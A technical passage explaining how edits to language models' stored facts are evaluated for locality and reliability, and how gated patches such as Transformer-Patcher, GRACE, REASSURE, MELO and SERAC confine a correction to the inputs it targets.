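Here yᵢ is the right answer to test input xᵢ, and m is a score suited to the task, such as accuracy or perplexity. For question answering, m is F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the right one. Edit retention is the same formula applied to the corrected inputs.

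Test retention and the test retain rate have similar names but different scales, because only the retain rate is divided by the original model's score. On one question-answering task, GRACE's test retention was 0.69 and the original model's score was 0.72, so the loss was about 4%. A retain rate of 0.69 would mean that the model had lost almost a third of its right answers.

### Choosing the unrelated inputs

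Researchers can't test every input outside the edit scope, so they test a sample. The choice of sample can decide the result, because side effects depend on how much an input overlaps with the edit inside the model. After an edit about the British prime minister, for example, a question about an earlier prime minister is a much harder test than a random question about chemistry.

Neighbourhood prompts provide harder tests. They come from CounterFact, the benchmark introduced with ROME, and ask about similar subjects whose right answer is the edited fact's old answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the edit moves Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A colleague called Mike also works in Illinois, so the neighbourhood prompt asks where Mike works. The model passes if

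p′(old answer | x) > p′(new answer | x)

This test catches an edit that has replaced Illinois with Massachusetts everywhere, but it compares only two answers. For example, a model asked "Who was prime minister of the UK in 2025?" would pass if it gave "Starmer" a probability of 2%, "Burnham" 1% and "Rishi Sunak" 90%, even though its most likely answer is wrong.

The comparison also partly reflects how natural each phrase sounds. Once "Massachusetts" has appeared, "Institute of Technology" is likely to follow, whatever the question was. An unedited Llama 3 model passed only 89.3% of the time, so not every failure after an edit is damage caused by the edit.

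Tests on nearby inputs can also miss damage to distant ones. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a GPT-2 XL model to correct false sentences in short biographies. With an editing method called Defer, perplexity rose only from 8.7 to 10.0 on biography sentences that were already accurate. On ordinary web text, it rose from 16 to more than 8,000, which means the model had lost its ability to predict such text.

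Tests of general capability are broader but coarse. A popular one is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) examined how well MMLU measures the locality of unstructured edits, in which a model learns a passage of free text instead of a one-line fact. Earlier work had tested locality by asking a few MMLU questions after each edit.

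Xiong and colleagues built a more specific test. For each of 1,975 edits, they collected three items:

- one based on a Wikipedia passage on a related topic that didn't contain the edited facts
- one based on a random Wikipedia passage
- a short factual question from an existing editing dataset

They then edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct one passage at a time with each of seven methods and ran both tests. On the new items, they scored how similar the edited model's answers were to the original model's, once for meaning and once, with ROUGE-L, for wording. Identical answers would score 100 on both. The table shows the results for 975 of the edits.

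| Editing method | Change in MMLU accuracy (percentage points) | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | −0.08 | 82.0 | 55.7 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.23 | 83.4 | 59.3 |
| FT-UKE (fine-tuning) | −0.35 | 80.4 | 48.5 |
| ROME | −0.80 | 79.6 | 45.5 |
| AdaLoRA-UKE (adapter) | −1.01 | 77.2 | 36.6 |
| UnKE | −1.11 | 77.8 | 43.3 |
| AnyEdit | −1.17 | 79.2 | 43.3 |

On MMLU, the worst method lost only 1.17 points from an original accuracy of 64.06%. On the new items, every method lost at least 16 points in similarity of meaning and 40 in similarity of wording, and the gaps between methods were much wider than on MMLU. In the other 1,000 edits, the largest MMLU loss was 1.62 points.

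The two tests rank the methods in a similar order in the table, but on the other 1,000 edits AnyEdit did worst on MMLU and best on similarity of meaning. This contradicts the idea that MMLU is a less sensitive version of the same measurement. With differences this small and only a few exam questions per edit, the MMLU ranking may be mostly chance, as Xiong and colleagues also suspect.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the scoring changed too. MMLU accuracy changes only when the model picks a different option, while a similarity score falls with any rewording, even if the model has forgotten nothing. Even before editing, the model's answers to the edit questions scored about 64 for similarity of meaning to the desired answers, so a score of 80 may indicate more change than it appears to.

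A large drop in a model's MMLU score is good evidence that an edit has damaged the model, but a steady score is weak evidence of locality because MMLU doesn't test most of the facts an edit might disturb.

### Supplying part of the answer during scoring

When a language model writes an answer, it normally predicts each token from the ones it has already written. Under teacher forcing, a researcher supplies the correct earlier tokens instead and checks whether the model predicts the next one. The method comes from training, where it stops early mistakes from disrupting the rest of an example. It takes little compute because the model can process a question and its complete answer in one pass.

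Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, illustrate the problem with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The right answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Left to itself, the edited model in their example writes "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong. Under teacher forcing, the scoring goes as follows:

| Correct words supplied so far | Model's next word | Correct next word |
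|---|---|---|
| (none) | Beyoncé | BC |
| BC | Jean | Jean |
| BC Jean | is | and |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad |

The model gets three of the five words right and scores 60%, even though it would never have produced that answer. It gets the last word right because "Gad" is easy to predict after "Toby".

Liu and colleagues measured how high a model can score this way. They split the ZsRE questions by whether the unedited Llama 3 agreed with the dataset's answer. Its teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% where it agreed and 37.6% where it disagreed, so the score depended very little on whether the model could answer correctly. The rise from 38.6% to 43.3% after the MEMIT edits was also in teacher-forced accuracy.

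Yang and colleagues propose an alternative called WILD, short for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding". The model receives task instructions followed by the question and writes its own answer to a normal stopping point. Another language model then judges whether the answer is right. They tested WILD on QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, by making single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had got wrong. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 96.8% under the usual scoring and 38.5% under WILD.

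WILD changes several things at once, so Yang and colleagues also tested the changes separately on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions. The next table shows the results without task instructions. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT calculate weight changes, and GRACE and WISE add new parameters.

| Method | Teacher forcing, share of tokens right | Free generation, share of tokens right | Free generation, judged at the right answer's length | Free generation, judged at a normal stop |
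|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 47.8% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 46.1% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 30.1% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 4.6% |

Withholding the correct earlier tokens made little difference for most methods in this setting. It mattered more when task instructions came before the question. FT-M then fell from 93.7% to 80.0%, and GRACE from 41.2% to 3.6%.

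The biggest drop in the table came from letting the model decide when to stop. Teacher forcing supplies both the words and the length of the right answer, so it hides anything the model would have added. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another gave the correct winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating the name. Yang and colleagues count both as errors, but the repeated name suggests that the model had learned the fact and couldn't stop. A WILD score depends on both learning the fact and stopping after the answer, so 38.5% shouldn't be read as the share of facts the models learned.

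The scoring choices that affect reliability scores also affect locality scores. After 1,000 sequential edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, average locality across the methods was 35.9% under the usual scoring and 21.0% under WILD.

Free generation is also hard to score. An exact-match test rejects "MIT" when the dataset says "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A language model can judge such cases more sensibly, but *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) says this is expensive and sensitive to how the researcher words the instructions. The judge also assesses only the text, so it can't establish whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the edited model. The same paper says teacher forcing is still widely used in editing research, so published scores are comparable only if the scoring method is the same.

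### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 unrelated questions after an edit and finds that none of the answers has changed. If the true rate of change is r, the probability of this result is

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰

If an edit changed 0.3% of unrelated answers, a test of 1,000 unrelated questions would still have about a 5% chance of showing no changes. A test with no changes therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that answers a million unrelated questions a day would give 3,000 changed answers. In general, a test of n questions with no changes gives an upper limit of about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 questions.

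This limit matters more when a model is edited many times. If each edit changes one unrelated answer in 1,000, a single edit has a 37% chance of changing no answers on a 1,000-question test, but a long sequence of edits can spoil most unrelated answers.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users will ask. A thousand unchanged trivia answers give no upper bound on damage to arithmetic or programming. They also cover only the edit the developer tested. Some facts overlap with far more of the model's knowledge than others, so another edit made with the same method could do much more harm. Asking one question after each of 1,000 different edits would give a better estimate of the method's average damage, but would reveal almost nothing about any particular edit.

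## How an added neuron confines a correction

A gradient step that corrects one input also affects other inputs in proportion to their overlap with it. Transformer-Patcher, the editing method of Huang and colleagues, freezes the model and adds one neuron for each mistake. The neuron applies its correction only when the incoming hidden state scores above a threshold. Freezing the original weights does very little by itself to protect other inputs. Most of the protection comes from training the neuron to stay off for them.

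### One neuron for each mistake

In the key-value description of a feed-forward layer, a neuron is one key together with its value. The patch is one more pair, a key k and a value v, plus an offset b called its bias. Huang and colleagues add it to the model's last feed-forward layer, whose output becomes

FFN′(q) = FFN(q) + a·v

a = Act(q·k + b)

Here q is the hidden state entering the layer, and Act is the layer's activation function. With ReLU, the patch acts only when the score, q·k + b, is positive, so the key and bias form the gate. The value holds the correction. In a model with 768-dimensional hidden states, one patch consists of 1,537 numbers.

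A feed-forward layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so an extra neuron leaves the other contributions unchanged and has no effect on the output when its activation is zero. Geva and colleagues point out that the layer is almost identical to an older design called a neural memory, except that a neural memory applies softmax, which makes the weights on all the values add up to 1. With softmax, adding a key would reduce the weight on every existing value, even for inputs the new key barely matched.

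A "mistake" here is one wrong class label or one wrong token. To correct "Keir Starmer" to "Andy Burnham", the editor counts the tokens that the model gets wrong under teacher forcing. If each word is one token, the model gets "Andy" wrong, and it may also get "Burnham" wrong after being given "Andy". The editor adds one patch for each wrong token, up to five per answer. The model recomputes each patch's score at every token.

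Adding the neuron to the last layer makes the correction easier to learn, because no later layer can cancel it. Training only has to find a value v that raises the model's final score for "Andy" above its score for "Keir".

### The threshold in the worked example

In the earlier example, the corrected question was the vector (2, 1), and a gradient step added (0.4, 0.2) to the weights. Huang and colleagues start each patch's key at the mistake's hidden state divided by its squared length, so that the mistake initially scores 1. For (2, 1), that key is also (0.4, 0.2). With a bias of zero, an untrained patch would therefore affect other inputs as the gradient step did, applying 60% of its correction to the unrelated input (1, 1) and 120% to (3, 0).

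A different key and bias can do better. The table shows the pre-ReLU scores that three possible gates give to the same five inputs.

| Input to the layer | Key (2, 1), bias −4 | Key (1, 2), bias −3 | Key (10, 20), bias −33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected question, (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Paraphrase, (1.9, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Unrelated question, (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Unrelated question, (3, 0) | 2 | 0 | −3 |
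| Unrelated question, (−1, 2) | −4 | 0 | −3 |

The first gate keeps the direction of the corrected question and adds a threshold, which is enough to exclude (1, 1). But (3, 0) gets twice the intended correction because it is a longer vector. If the developer stores (3, 0) as an input to protect, training can turn the key towards (1, 2), which gives more weight to the second coordinate. That coordinate represents what is specific to the British prime minister. The paraphrase still gets 70% of the correction, and the three unrelated inputs get none.

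The second gate has no safety margin, since all three unrelated inputs lie exactly on its threshold. A slightly different input, (1.1, 1), would receive 10% of the correction. The third gate has the same direction but is ten times as steep, so the unrelated inputs can be lowered to −3. The neuron's value is one-seventh as large, so the corrected question gets the same correction as before. The paraphrase now gets 57% of it, so adding the margin makes the correction generalize somewhat less.

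### Four losses

Huang and colleagues train the key, bias and value together to minimise

edit loss + activation loss + 10 × (first memory loss + second memory loss)

The edit loss, which is the task's ordinary loss, can't train a ReLU patch that is inactive on the mistake. An inactive patch adds nothing to the output, and small changes to its key, bias or value don't alter that, so the gradient is zero.

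The activation loss solves this problem. If qₑ is the hidden state at the mistake, it equals

exp(−(qₑ·k + b))

This is 7.4 when the mistake's score is −2, 0.37 when it is 1, and less than 0.001 when it is 7. Training therefore raises the score, most strongly when the gate is shut.

The memory losses push in the other direction for other inputs. The editor keeps a sample of hidden states from examples the model has already seen, 40,000 of them in the main experiments. For each stored state qᵢ, it computes

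exp(qᵢ·k + b − β)

and the first memory loss is the average of the 1,000 largest results. Taking only the largest concentrates the training on the stored inputs most likely to open the gate. If (3, 0) were the only stored input and β were zero, the loss would be 7.4 for the first gate in the table, 1 for the second and 0.05 for the third.

Huang and colleagues describe β as the highest acceptable score for an unrelated input, and set it to 0 for ReLU and −3 for GELU, a smoother activation function. But subtracting β inside an exponential only multiplies the loss by a constant, about 20 for β = −3. This gives the loss more weight without enforcing a limit, so training can leave the scores of some stored inputs above β and keeps lowering scores that are already below it.

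The second memory loss applies the same averaging to the difference between each stored input's score and the mistake's score. It falls as the mistake's score rises relative to the stored inputs' scores.

The gate is a linear classifier with one positive example, the mistake, and thousands of negative ones, the stored inputs. A lower bias reduces the first memory loss but raises the activation loss. To reduce both, training has to turn the key towards a direction in which the mistake differs from the stored inputs, as it did when the key turned from (2, 1) towards (1, 2).

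Because the model is frozen, the layers that produce these hidden states don't change, so the stored vectors stay valid and the editor doesn't need to keep the original text. Huang and colleagues say they could use hundreds of thousands of stored vectors at once with little extra memory or computation. A KL penalty on the model's outputs takes more computation because the editor has to run the original text through the model before and after the change.

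### What gets through a shut gate

With ReLU, a shut gate contributes exactly zero. BERT and BART, the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments, use GELU, which multiplies a score z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks, 2016) explains that GELU weights inputs by size, whereas ReLU gates them by sign. A score of −1 gives an activation of −0.16, and a score of −3 gives −0.004. The entries of the patch's value start out between 0 and 5, so a score of −3 shifts each number in the layer's output by at most about 0.02. That is unlikely to change an answer unless two candidates were almost tied, but f′(x) = f(x) no longer holds exactly.

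The leak can be larger in newer models. Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Kolpona*, correct recurring errors in hardware code by writing single neurons into Qwen models. They calculate the weights from a formula instead of training them, but each neuron has the same kind of gate. Its contribution for an input x is

u · silu(g·x) · (p·x)

where g is the gate's key, u is the value, and p is an extra vector that measures something else about the input. The function silu(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that approaches zero as z becomes very negative. Farazi and colleagues prove that if the score g·x is −τ or lower, for τ of at least 1, the size of the contribution is at most

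τe^(−τ) · |p·x| · ‖u‖

The factor τe^(−τ) is about 0.15 for τ = 3 and 0.0005 for τ = 10. At a score of −3, this activation function leaks about 35 times as much as GELU, so a margin that works for one model may be too small for another. Farazi and colleagues discarded an early edit that had a shallow threshold and leaked into every position in the text.

An edit's side effects also have a proven limit. If shut gates never change a token, the edit can't change the model's success rate by more than the probability that a gate opens while the model is writing. An unrelated answer is therefore safe as long as no gate opens by mistake, but a mistaken opening is more likely in a longer answer. If a gate had a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening at each unrelated token, independently each time, it would open during about 10% of 10,000-token answers.

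### Freezing alone does not give locality

Huang and colleagues tested the memory losses by removing or replacing them. For question answering, they edited BART-base, a 139-million-parameter model, on ZsRE questions. They averaged the results over 20 separate sequences, each with about 139 mistakes to correct.

| How the patches were trained | Corrections that worked | Paraphrases answered correctly | Corrections kept to the end | Training accuracy kept | Test accuracy kept |
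|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory losses | 99% | 94% | 21% | 6.9% | 15.4% |
| KL penalty instead | 94% | 69% | 49% | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| First memory loss only | 95% | 82% | 94% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Both memory losses | 100% | 82% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The original model answered 56.6% of the sampled training questions correctly. It answered about 3.9% correctly with patches trained without the memory losses, and about 56.4% with patches trained with both memory losses. The original weights were frozen in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the patches.

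Without the memory losses, the activation loss pushes each gate open and nothing keeps it closed for other inputs. Huang and colleagues checked this in their fact-checking experiment by recording how active patches were on mistakes that belonged to earlier patches. The average activation was 15.7 without the memory losses and 0.00 with them. In a sample of question-answering patches that they plotted, each patch was active almost only on its own mistake.

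The losses reduce generality, lowering paraphrase accuracy from 94% to 82%. Accuracy is higher without them because the gate then opens for almost every input, including paraphrases.

The KL penalty preserved far more of the model's existing behavior than no penalty did, but it also tended to suppress the patches' activation on the mistakes they were meant to correct, since switching a patch off everywhere is one easy way to keep the model's outputs unchanged. A patch's average activation on its own mistake was 1.12 with the KL penalty and 6.78 with the memory losses.

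The effect was smaller in fact-checking than on ZsRE. A BERT model that labels claims as true or false kept 99.9% of its training accuracy with the memory losses, 73.7% without them, and 99.6% with the KL penalty. The drop may be smaller partly because a damaged model still gets many true-or-false questions right by chance. The ZsRE result is the clearest evidence that frozen weights don't guarantee locality, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

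The second memory loss seems to matter more for reliability than for locality. Removing it reduced successful corrections from 100% to 95%, while retained training accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 99.1%.

### Which layer to patch

Huang and colleagues also tried the patch in each of the six layers of BART's decoder, the part that generates the answer. Patches in the bottom two layers did not produce effective edits. Paraphrase accuracy rose from 74% with the patch in the third layer to 81% with it in the last, and the other measures changed less.

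A patch in the last layer may be easier to train because it affects only the wrong token, while a patch near the bottom affects every token in the sequence. Earlier work also found evidence that upper layers represent meaning and lower layers represent surface features, which would explain why a gate near the top recognises more paraphrases. Patching the last layer also takes less computation because the editor can compute the earlier layers once and reuse the results.

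The best layer for the added neuron may differ between models. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) also added a single neuron, but found that its effect varied greatly with the layer. They chose the layer separately for each model and moved the gate from the neuron into a separate network.

Yao and colleagues found large differences between models even with the patch in the last layer. On ZsRE, 97.1% of Transformer-Patcher's corrections worked in GPT-J and only 30.5% in T5-XL. The patch is in T5's decoder, so they suggest that the encoder, which reads the question, may retain the old knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because BART also has an encoder and almost all of its corrections worked.

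### The gate depends on the stored sample

The memory losses use only the inputs the editor has stored, so they may not protect others. In the worked example, storing (3, 0) turned the key from (2, 1) towards (1, 2). An unrelated input at (1, 2) scores 0 with the first gate and gets no correction, but it scores 2 with the second gate and gets twice the intended correction. This error doesn't increase the losses unless the memory contains a similar input. The gate also opens for every input on one side of a flat boundary, however far that input is from the corrected question.

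Theory gives some reason to expect fewer such accidents in high dimensions. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) proposes correcting an existing AI system by adding small threshold units, and demonstrates the idea on a network that detects pedestrians in images. It shows that if points are spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball, one linear threshold can separate a random point from a billion others with probability about 0.996.

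The proof relies on the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In a ball of radius 1, a random point almost certainly lies more than 0.8 from the centre. A flat cut 0.8 from the centre can then isolate that point, because the piece beyond the cut holds at most four trillionths of the ball's volume. Out of a billion random points, an average of at most 0.004 would fall in that piece.

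Hidden states, though, often crowd into a narrow cone. A follow-up, *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018), extends the theory to wider families of distributions but acknowledges that data from real use are practically never independent draws from one distribution. The 2016 result also concerns a single isolated point, whereas an editing gate must also activate on paraphrases. Even if a suitable threshold exists, training on a sample may not find it.

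Huang and colleagues tested the effect of memory size by reducing the memory from 40,000 hidden states to as few as 5,000 on the question-answering task. Reliability and the three measures of retained behaviour fell only slightly, and generality rose slightly. A fairly small memory was therefore enough to protect the model's answers to other questions of the same kind.

This doesn't answer the objection, because the stored inputs and the questions used to measure training accuracy came from the same training set. The two samples didn't overlap, but they contained the same sort of question. A larger memory from that source covers familiar inputs more densely but gives the gate no information about unfamiliar ones.

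Huang and colleagues' other measurements hint that patches respond differently to stored and new inputs. When they updated the memory during editing, activations averaged 0.00 on earlier mistakes and 0.10 on random mistakes from the test set. An average of 0.10 is small compared with 6.78, but a GELU patch would give only 0.004 at a score of −3, so either many of the test-set inputs scored well above −3 or a few activated the patch strongly. When the memory was kept fixed, the share of earlier corrections that survived on ZsRE fell from 99% to 97%.

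The gate performs much worse in tests on inputs close to the edit. The next table compares Transformer-Patcher's locality on ZsRE with its locality on CounterFact, whose prompts are about similar subjects. Yao and colleagues ran the first test, and the rest come from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Tested by | Locality on ZsRE | Locality on CounterFact |
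|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Yao and colleagues | 96.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-J | Chen and colleagues | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT2-XL | Chen and colleagues | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chen and colleagues | 99.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chen and colleagues | 94.7% | 79.8% |

The two GPT-J results on CounterFact differ widely, probably in part because they were scored differently. Yao and colleagues require the edited model to make the same prediction as before, while Chen and colleagues accept the old prediction if it is still among the edited model's top five. But the direction is the same in every row, and the 62.7% for Qwen3-1.7B looks, if anything, worse given the lenient scoring.

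At least one method handles similar subjects well. In Yao and colleagues' test, ROME scored 93.6% on the same CounterFact questions, while fine-tuning one layer scored 1.0%. The gated patch's score was much closer to that of fine-tuning than to ROME's.

In GPT-J, the gate may have opened for a type of question, such as where someone works, largely regardless of who the question was about. Two further results from Yao and colleagues fit this hypothesis. When they asked about other attributes of the edited subject, the answer stayed the same 91.5% of the time. When they replaced the subject's name with an alias, the edited model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. Such a gate would handle aliases well but open wrongly for similar subjects. One could test the hypothesis directly by adding similar subjects to the memory and retraining the patches.

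A developer can check the gate on inputs that weren't used to build it. Farazi and colleagues set each threshold above the scores of nearly all the ordinary text positions they sampled, and keep the gate only if it also works on held-out positions. They then count how often it opens across several hundred thousand ordinary positions before testing the edit. If no linear threshold separates an error from ordinary text, they leave that error uncorrected. These checks can reveal a bad gate before release, but they cover only the kinds of text in the sample.

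Another approach removes the sample altogether. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), the gate comes from a chosen region of inputs. A function g equals 1 inside the region and drops quickly to 0 outside it, and the patch adds

ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

where p is the correction and K is at least as large as any correction the patch could make. Suppose p = 2 and K = 5. Inside the region the patch adds ReLU(2) − ReLU(−2) = 2. Where g has reached 0, it adds ReLU(−3) − ReLU(−7) = 0. Apart from a thin zone at the boundary, locality holds by construction for every input outside the region, including those nobody thought to test. But somebody has to specify the region first, and for a question about the prime minister nobody has an exact description of the hidden states that all its paraphrases produce.

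## Other ways to decide when a patch applies

Transformer-Patcher's gate divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary and opens for everything on one side. Other editing methods also leave the original weights frozen but draw the boundary differently. GRACE applies its patch inside a small ball around the corrected input. SERAC (Mitchell et al., 2022) uses a trained classifier to identify which questions an edit covers. WISE edits a copy of one weight matrix and decides when to use it by measuring how far the copy's output differs from the original's. REASSURE, from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, takes its boundary from the structure of the network.

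| Method | What it stores | When the patch acts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | The boundaries of a region and a correction | The input lies in the region | Paraphrases lie in other regions |
| GRACE | A hidden state, a replacement vector and a radius | The new hidden state lies within the radius | Conflicting edits shrink the radius and paraphrases miss it |
| SERAC | The text of the edit | The classifier gives a probability of at least 50% | A question resembles the edit but asks something else |
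| WISE | An edited copy of a weight matrix | The two matrices give sufficiently different outputs | An unrelated input happens to overlap strongly with the edits |

### A region taken from the network

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is on or off for a given input, and as long as no unit switches, the network computes one linear function. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a linear region, a flat-sided shape defined by inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. REASSURE computes the region around an input the network gets wrong and corrects the network there.

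The paper's example is a small network whose output should stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6. In the surrounding region the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). REASSURE finds the smallest linear correction that repairs the whole region, p(x) = −½x₁ − ½x₂. The output falls to 1.7 at (0.9, 0.9) and to exactly 2 at the corner.

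To confine the correction, the method builds a ramp from two ReLU units:

s(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz)

The ramp is 0 when z is −1/γ or lower, 1 when z is 0 or higher, and a straight line in between. A region with n inequalities gets the gate

g(x) = ReLU(s(b₁ − a₁·x) + … + s(bₙ − aₙ·x) − n + 1)

Inside the region every ramp equals 1, so g = n − n + 1 = 1. If an input breaks any inequality by at least 1/γ, the ramp for that inequality is 0, so the ramps add up to at most n − 1 and g is 0. The patch formula from the previous section then adds exactly zero. Only a thin border around the region receives part of the correction, and a larger γ makes it thinner.

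The paper proves that this procedure always finds a repair and that the repaired region meets the stated requirement. If γ is large enough, regions that don't touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the requirement still do. No ReLU network that is linear on the repaired region could make the repair with a smaller maximum change to the output.

These theorems cover only ReLU networks, which excludes language models that use GELU or SwiGLU. Limiting an edit to one linear region would also work poorly for questions. Rewording a question changes many activations in the model, and if even one unit switches on or off, the paraphrase falls in a different region, where the edit would not apply.

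For large networks, REASSURE can start the patch at an intermediate layer. It then guarantees locality for that layer's hidden states but not for the original inputs, because inputs that look unrelated may produce similar hidden states. Any gate that uses hidden states has the same limitation.

### A ball around the corrected input

GRACE works at one chosen layer. For each edit, Hartvigsen and colleagues store a key k, which is the hidden state entering the layer, a value v, which can replace the layer's output, and a radius ε. For a new hidden state h, the method finds the nearest key by straight-line distance and applies the rule

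output = v, if ‖h − k‖ < ε

output = layer(h), otherwise

GRACE trains only the value, using up to 100 gradient steps, so that the later layers turn it into the desired answer. When the model generates text, GRACE replaces the layer's output only at the last token of the prompt. Unlike Transformer-Patcher, it doesn't need a stored sample of unrelated inputs.

In the worked example, a ball of radius 0.5 around the corrected question (2, 1) gives the desired result for every input.

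| Input to the layer | Distance from (2, 1) | Does the patch act? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, (1.9, 0.9) | 0.14 | Yes |
| Unrelated question, (1, 1) | 1.00 | No |
| Unrelated question, (3, 0) | 1.41 | No |
| Unrelated question, (1, 2) | 1.41 | No |
| Unrelated question, (−1, 2) | 3.16 | No |

One of the linear gates in the previous section gave the input (1, 2) twice the intended correction. A ball around the key is bounded in every direction, so it excludes this input without requiring it to be stored. But a paraphrase at (1.5, 0.8), 0.54 away from the key, also falls outside the ball and gets no correction.

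As more mistakes arrive, GRACE compares each one with the nearest key and does one of three things:

- Add: if the distance is greater than the key's radius plus the initial radius, the mistake gets a new entry with the initial radius.
- Expand: if the mistake is closer than that and needs the same answer, the existing radius grows by the initial radius.
- Split: if the mistake is closer than that but needs a different answer, it gets its own entry, and both radii become half the distance between the two keys.

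Suppose the initial radius is 0.5 and the model gets another wording of the British question wrong, at (2.8, 1). This is 0.8 from the key, so the ball expands to a radius of 1. A further wording at (2, 2.4), 1.4 from the key, expands it to 1.5. The ball now includes the unrelated inputs (1, 1) and (3, 0). (The paper's prose describes a smaller expansion, just enough to take in the new wording, but a radius slightly above 1.4 would still admit (1, 1).)

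Splitting has the opposite effect. If the question about who was prime minister in 2025 has the hidden state (2.2, 1), the original ball of radius 0.5 includes it, and the model wrongly answers "Burnham". When the developer corrects this, both radii become 0.1. The model now answers the 2025 question correctly, but the paraphrase at (1.9, 0.9) falls outside the ball, so the model again answers it with "Starmer".

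Each time a conflicting edit lands inside a ball, the radius shrinks by more than half, so nine conflicts would reduce a radius of 500 to less than 1. *WISE* reports this kind of decay with GRACE on Llama-2-7B, where paraphrases fell outside the balls at every initial radius tested, from 1 to 500. It also suggests that the last token's hidden state represents a question's meaning poorly in models of this type.

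GRACE's entries are easy to inspect, and deleting one undoes its edit. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiments, one key covered five questions about the design of the Queen Victoria Building. One of them, "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?", asks about the client, not the architect. The dataset wrongly labels it a paraphrase, so the tests count applying the edit to it as correct.

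A ball also doesn't cover the logical consequences of an edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that correcting the name of the latest pandemic in the United States leaves the model's answer about the second-to-last one unchanged.

### Gates that switch on a larger patch

A GRACE value is a single vector that leads to a single answer. The same kind of gate can instead switch on a set of weights, which can produce different outputs for different inputs.

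*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. That product is a sum of outer products, one for each column of B and the matching row of A. MELO divides these outer products into blocks and trains a separate block for each batch of edits. For example, 1,000 edits in batches of 100 take up ten blocks, which might have two outer products each.

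The gate compares the last hidden state at an earlier layer with clusters of stored keys. If the state lies within the radius of the nearest cluster, MELO looks up the closest key in that cluster and loads its block. Otherwise it loads zeros, and the model computes with W alone. The rules for adding, expanding and splitting clusters resemble GRACE's, except that a cluster expands only as far as the new key. If a conflict shrinks a cluster, MELO deletes the edits left outside it.

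In this design, the gate determines which questions get a new answer, largely independently of the block that determines what the answer is. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of outer products per block, larger blocks usually made edits more successful and more general, but locality stayed the same.

Edits also differ in how far they should reach. Correcting the name of one cat should affect only that cat, while correcting the name of a breed should affect every cat of that breed. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *BalancEdit*, therefore set the radius separately for each edit. They work with models that answer questions about images, and switch on a fine-tuned copy of a whole layer. The radius is

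ε = (1 − α) × (distance to a paraphrase) + α × (distance to a negative example)

where α is a number the developer chooses. The paraphrase rewords the question and keeps the image, while the negative example replaces the image with a plain black one. If these lie 0.14 and 1 away from the key, α = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.57.

One of their edits changes a computer's brand from HP to Lenovo. GRACE corrected the output for the original image but not for another picture of an HP computer. MEND, the method from the Mexican example, corrected both but also produced "Lenovo" for a Dell and for a black image. BalancEdit produced the right output for all four images. A black image is easy to produce and works for almost any question, but it isn't necessarily near the edge of the edit scope. If a picture of a Dell is closer to the key than the black image is, the formula can still set the radius too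 wide.

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) combines BalancEdit's gate with LoRA in a method called BELoRA. On a medical image model, BELoRA did better overall than BalancEdit or ungated LoRA. Patching only the late layers was better for locality, and patching the middle layers as well was better for generality.

### A trained judge of scope

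SERAC stores each edit as text, for example "Who is the UK PM? Andy Burnham". For every new question, a classifier estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is below 50%, the original model answers. Otherwise, a separate small model answers, using the question and the edit with the highest probability as input.

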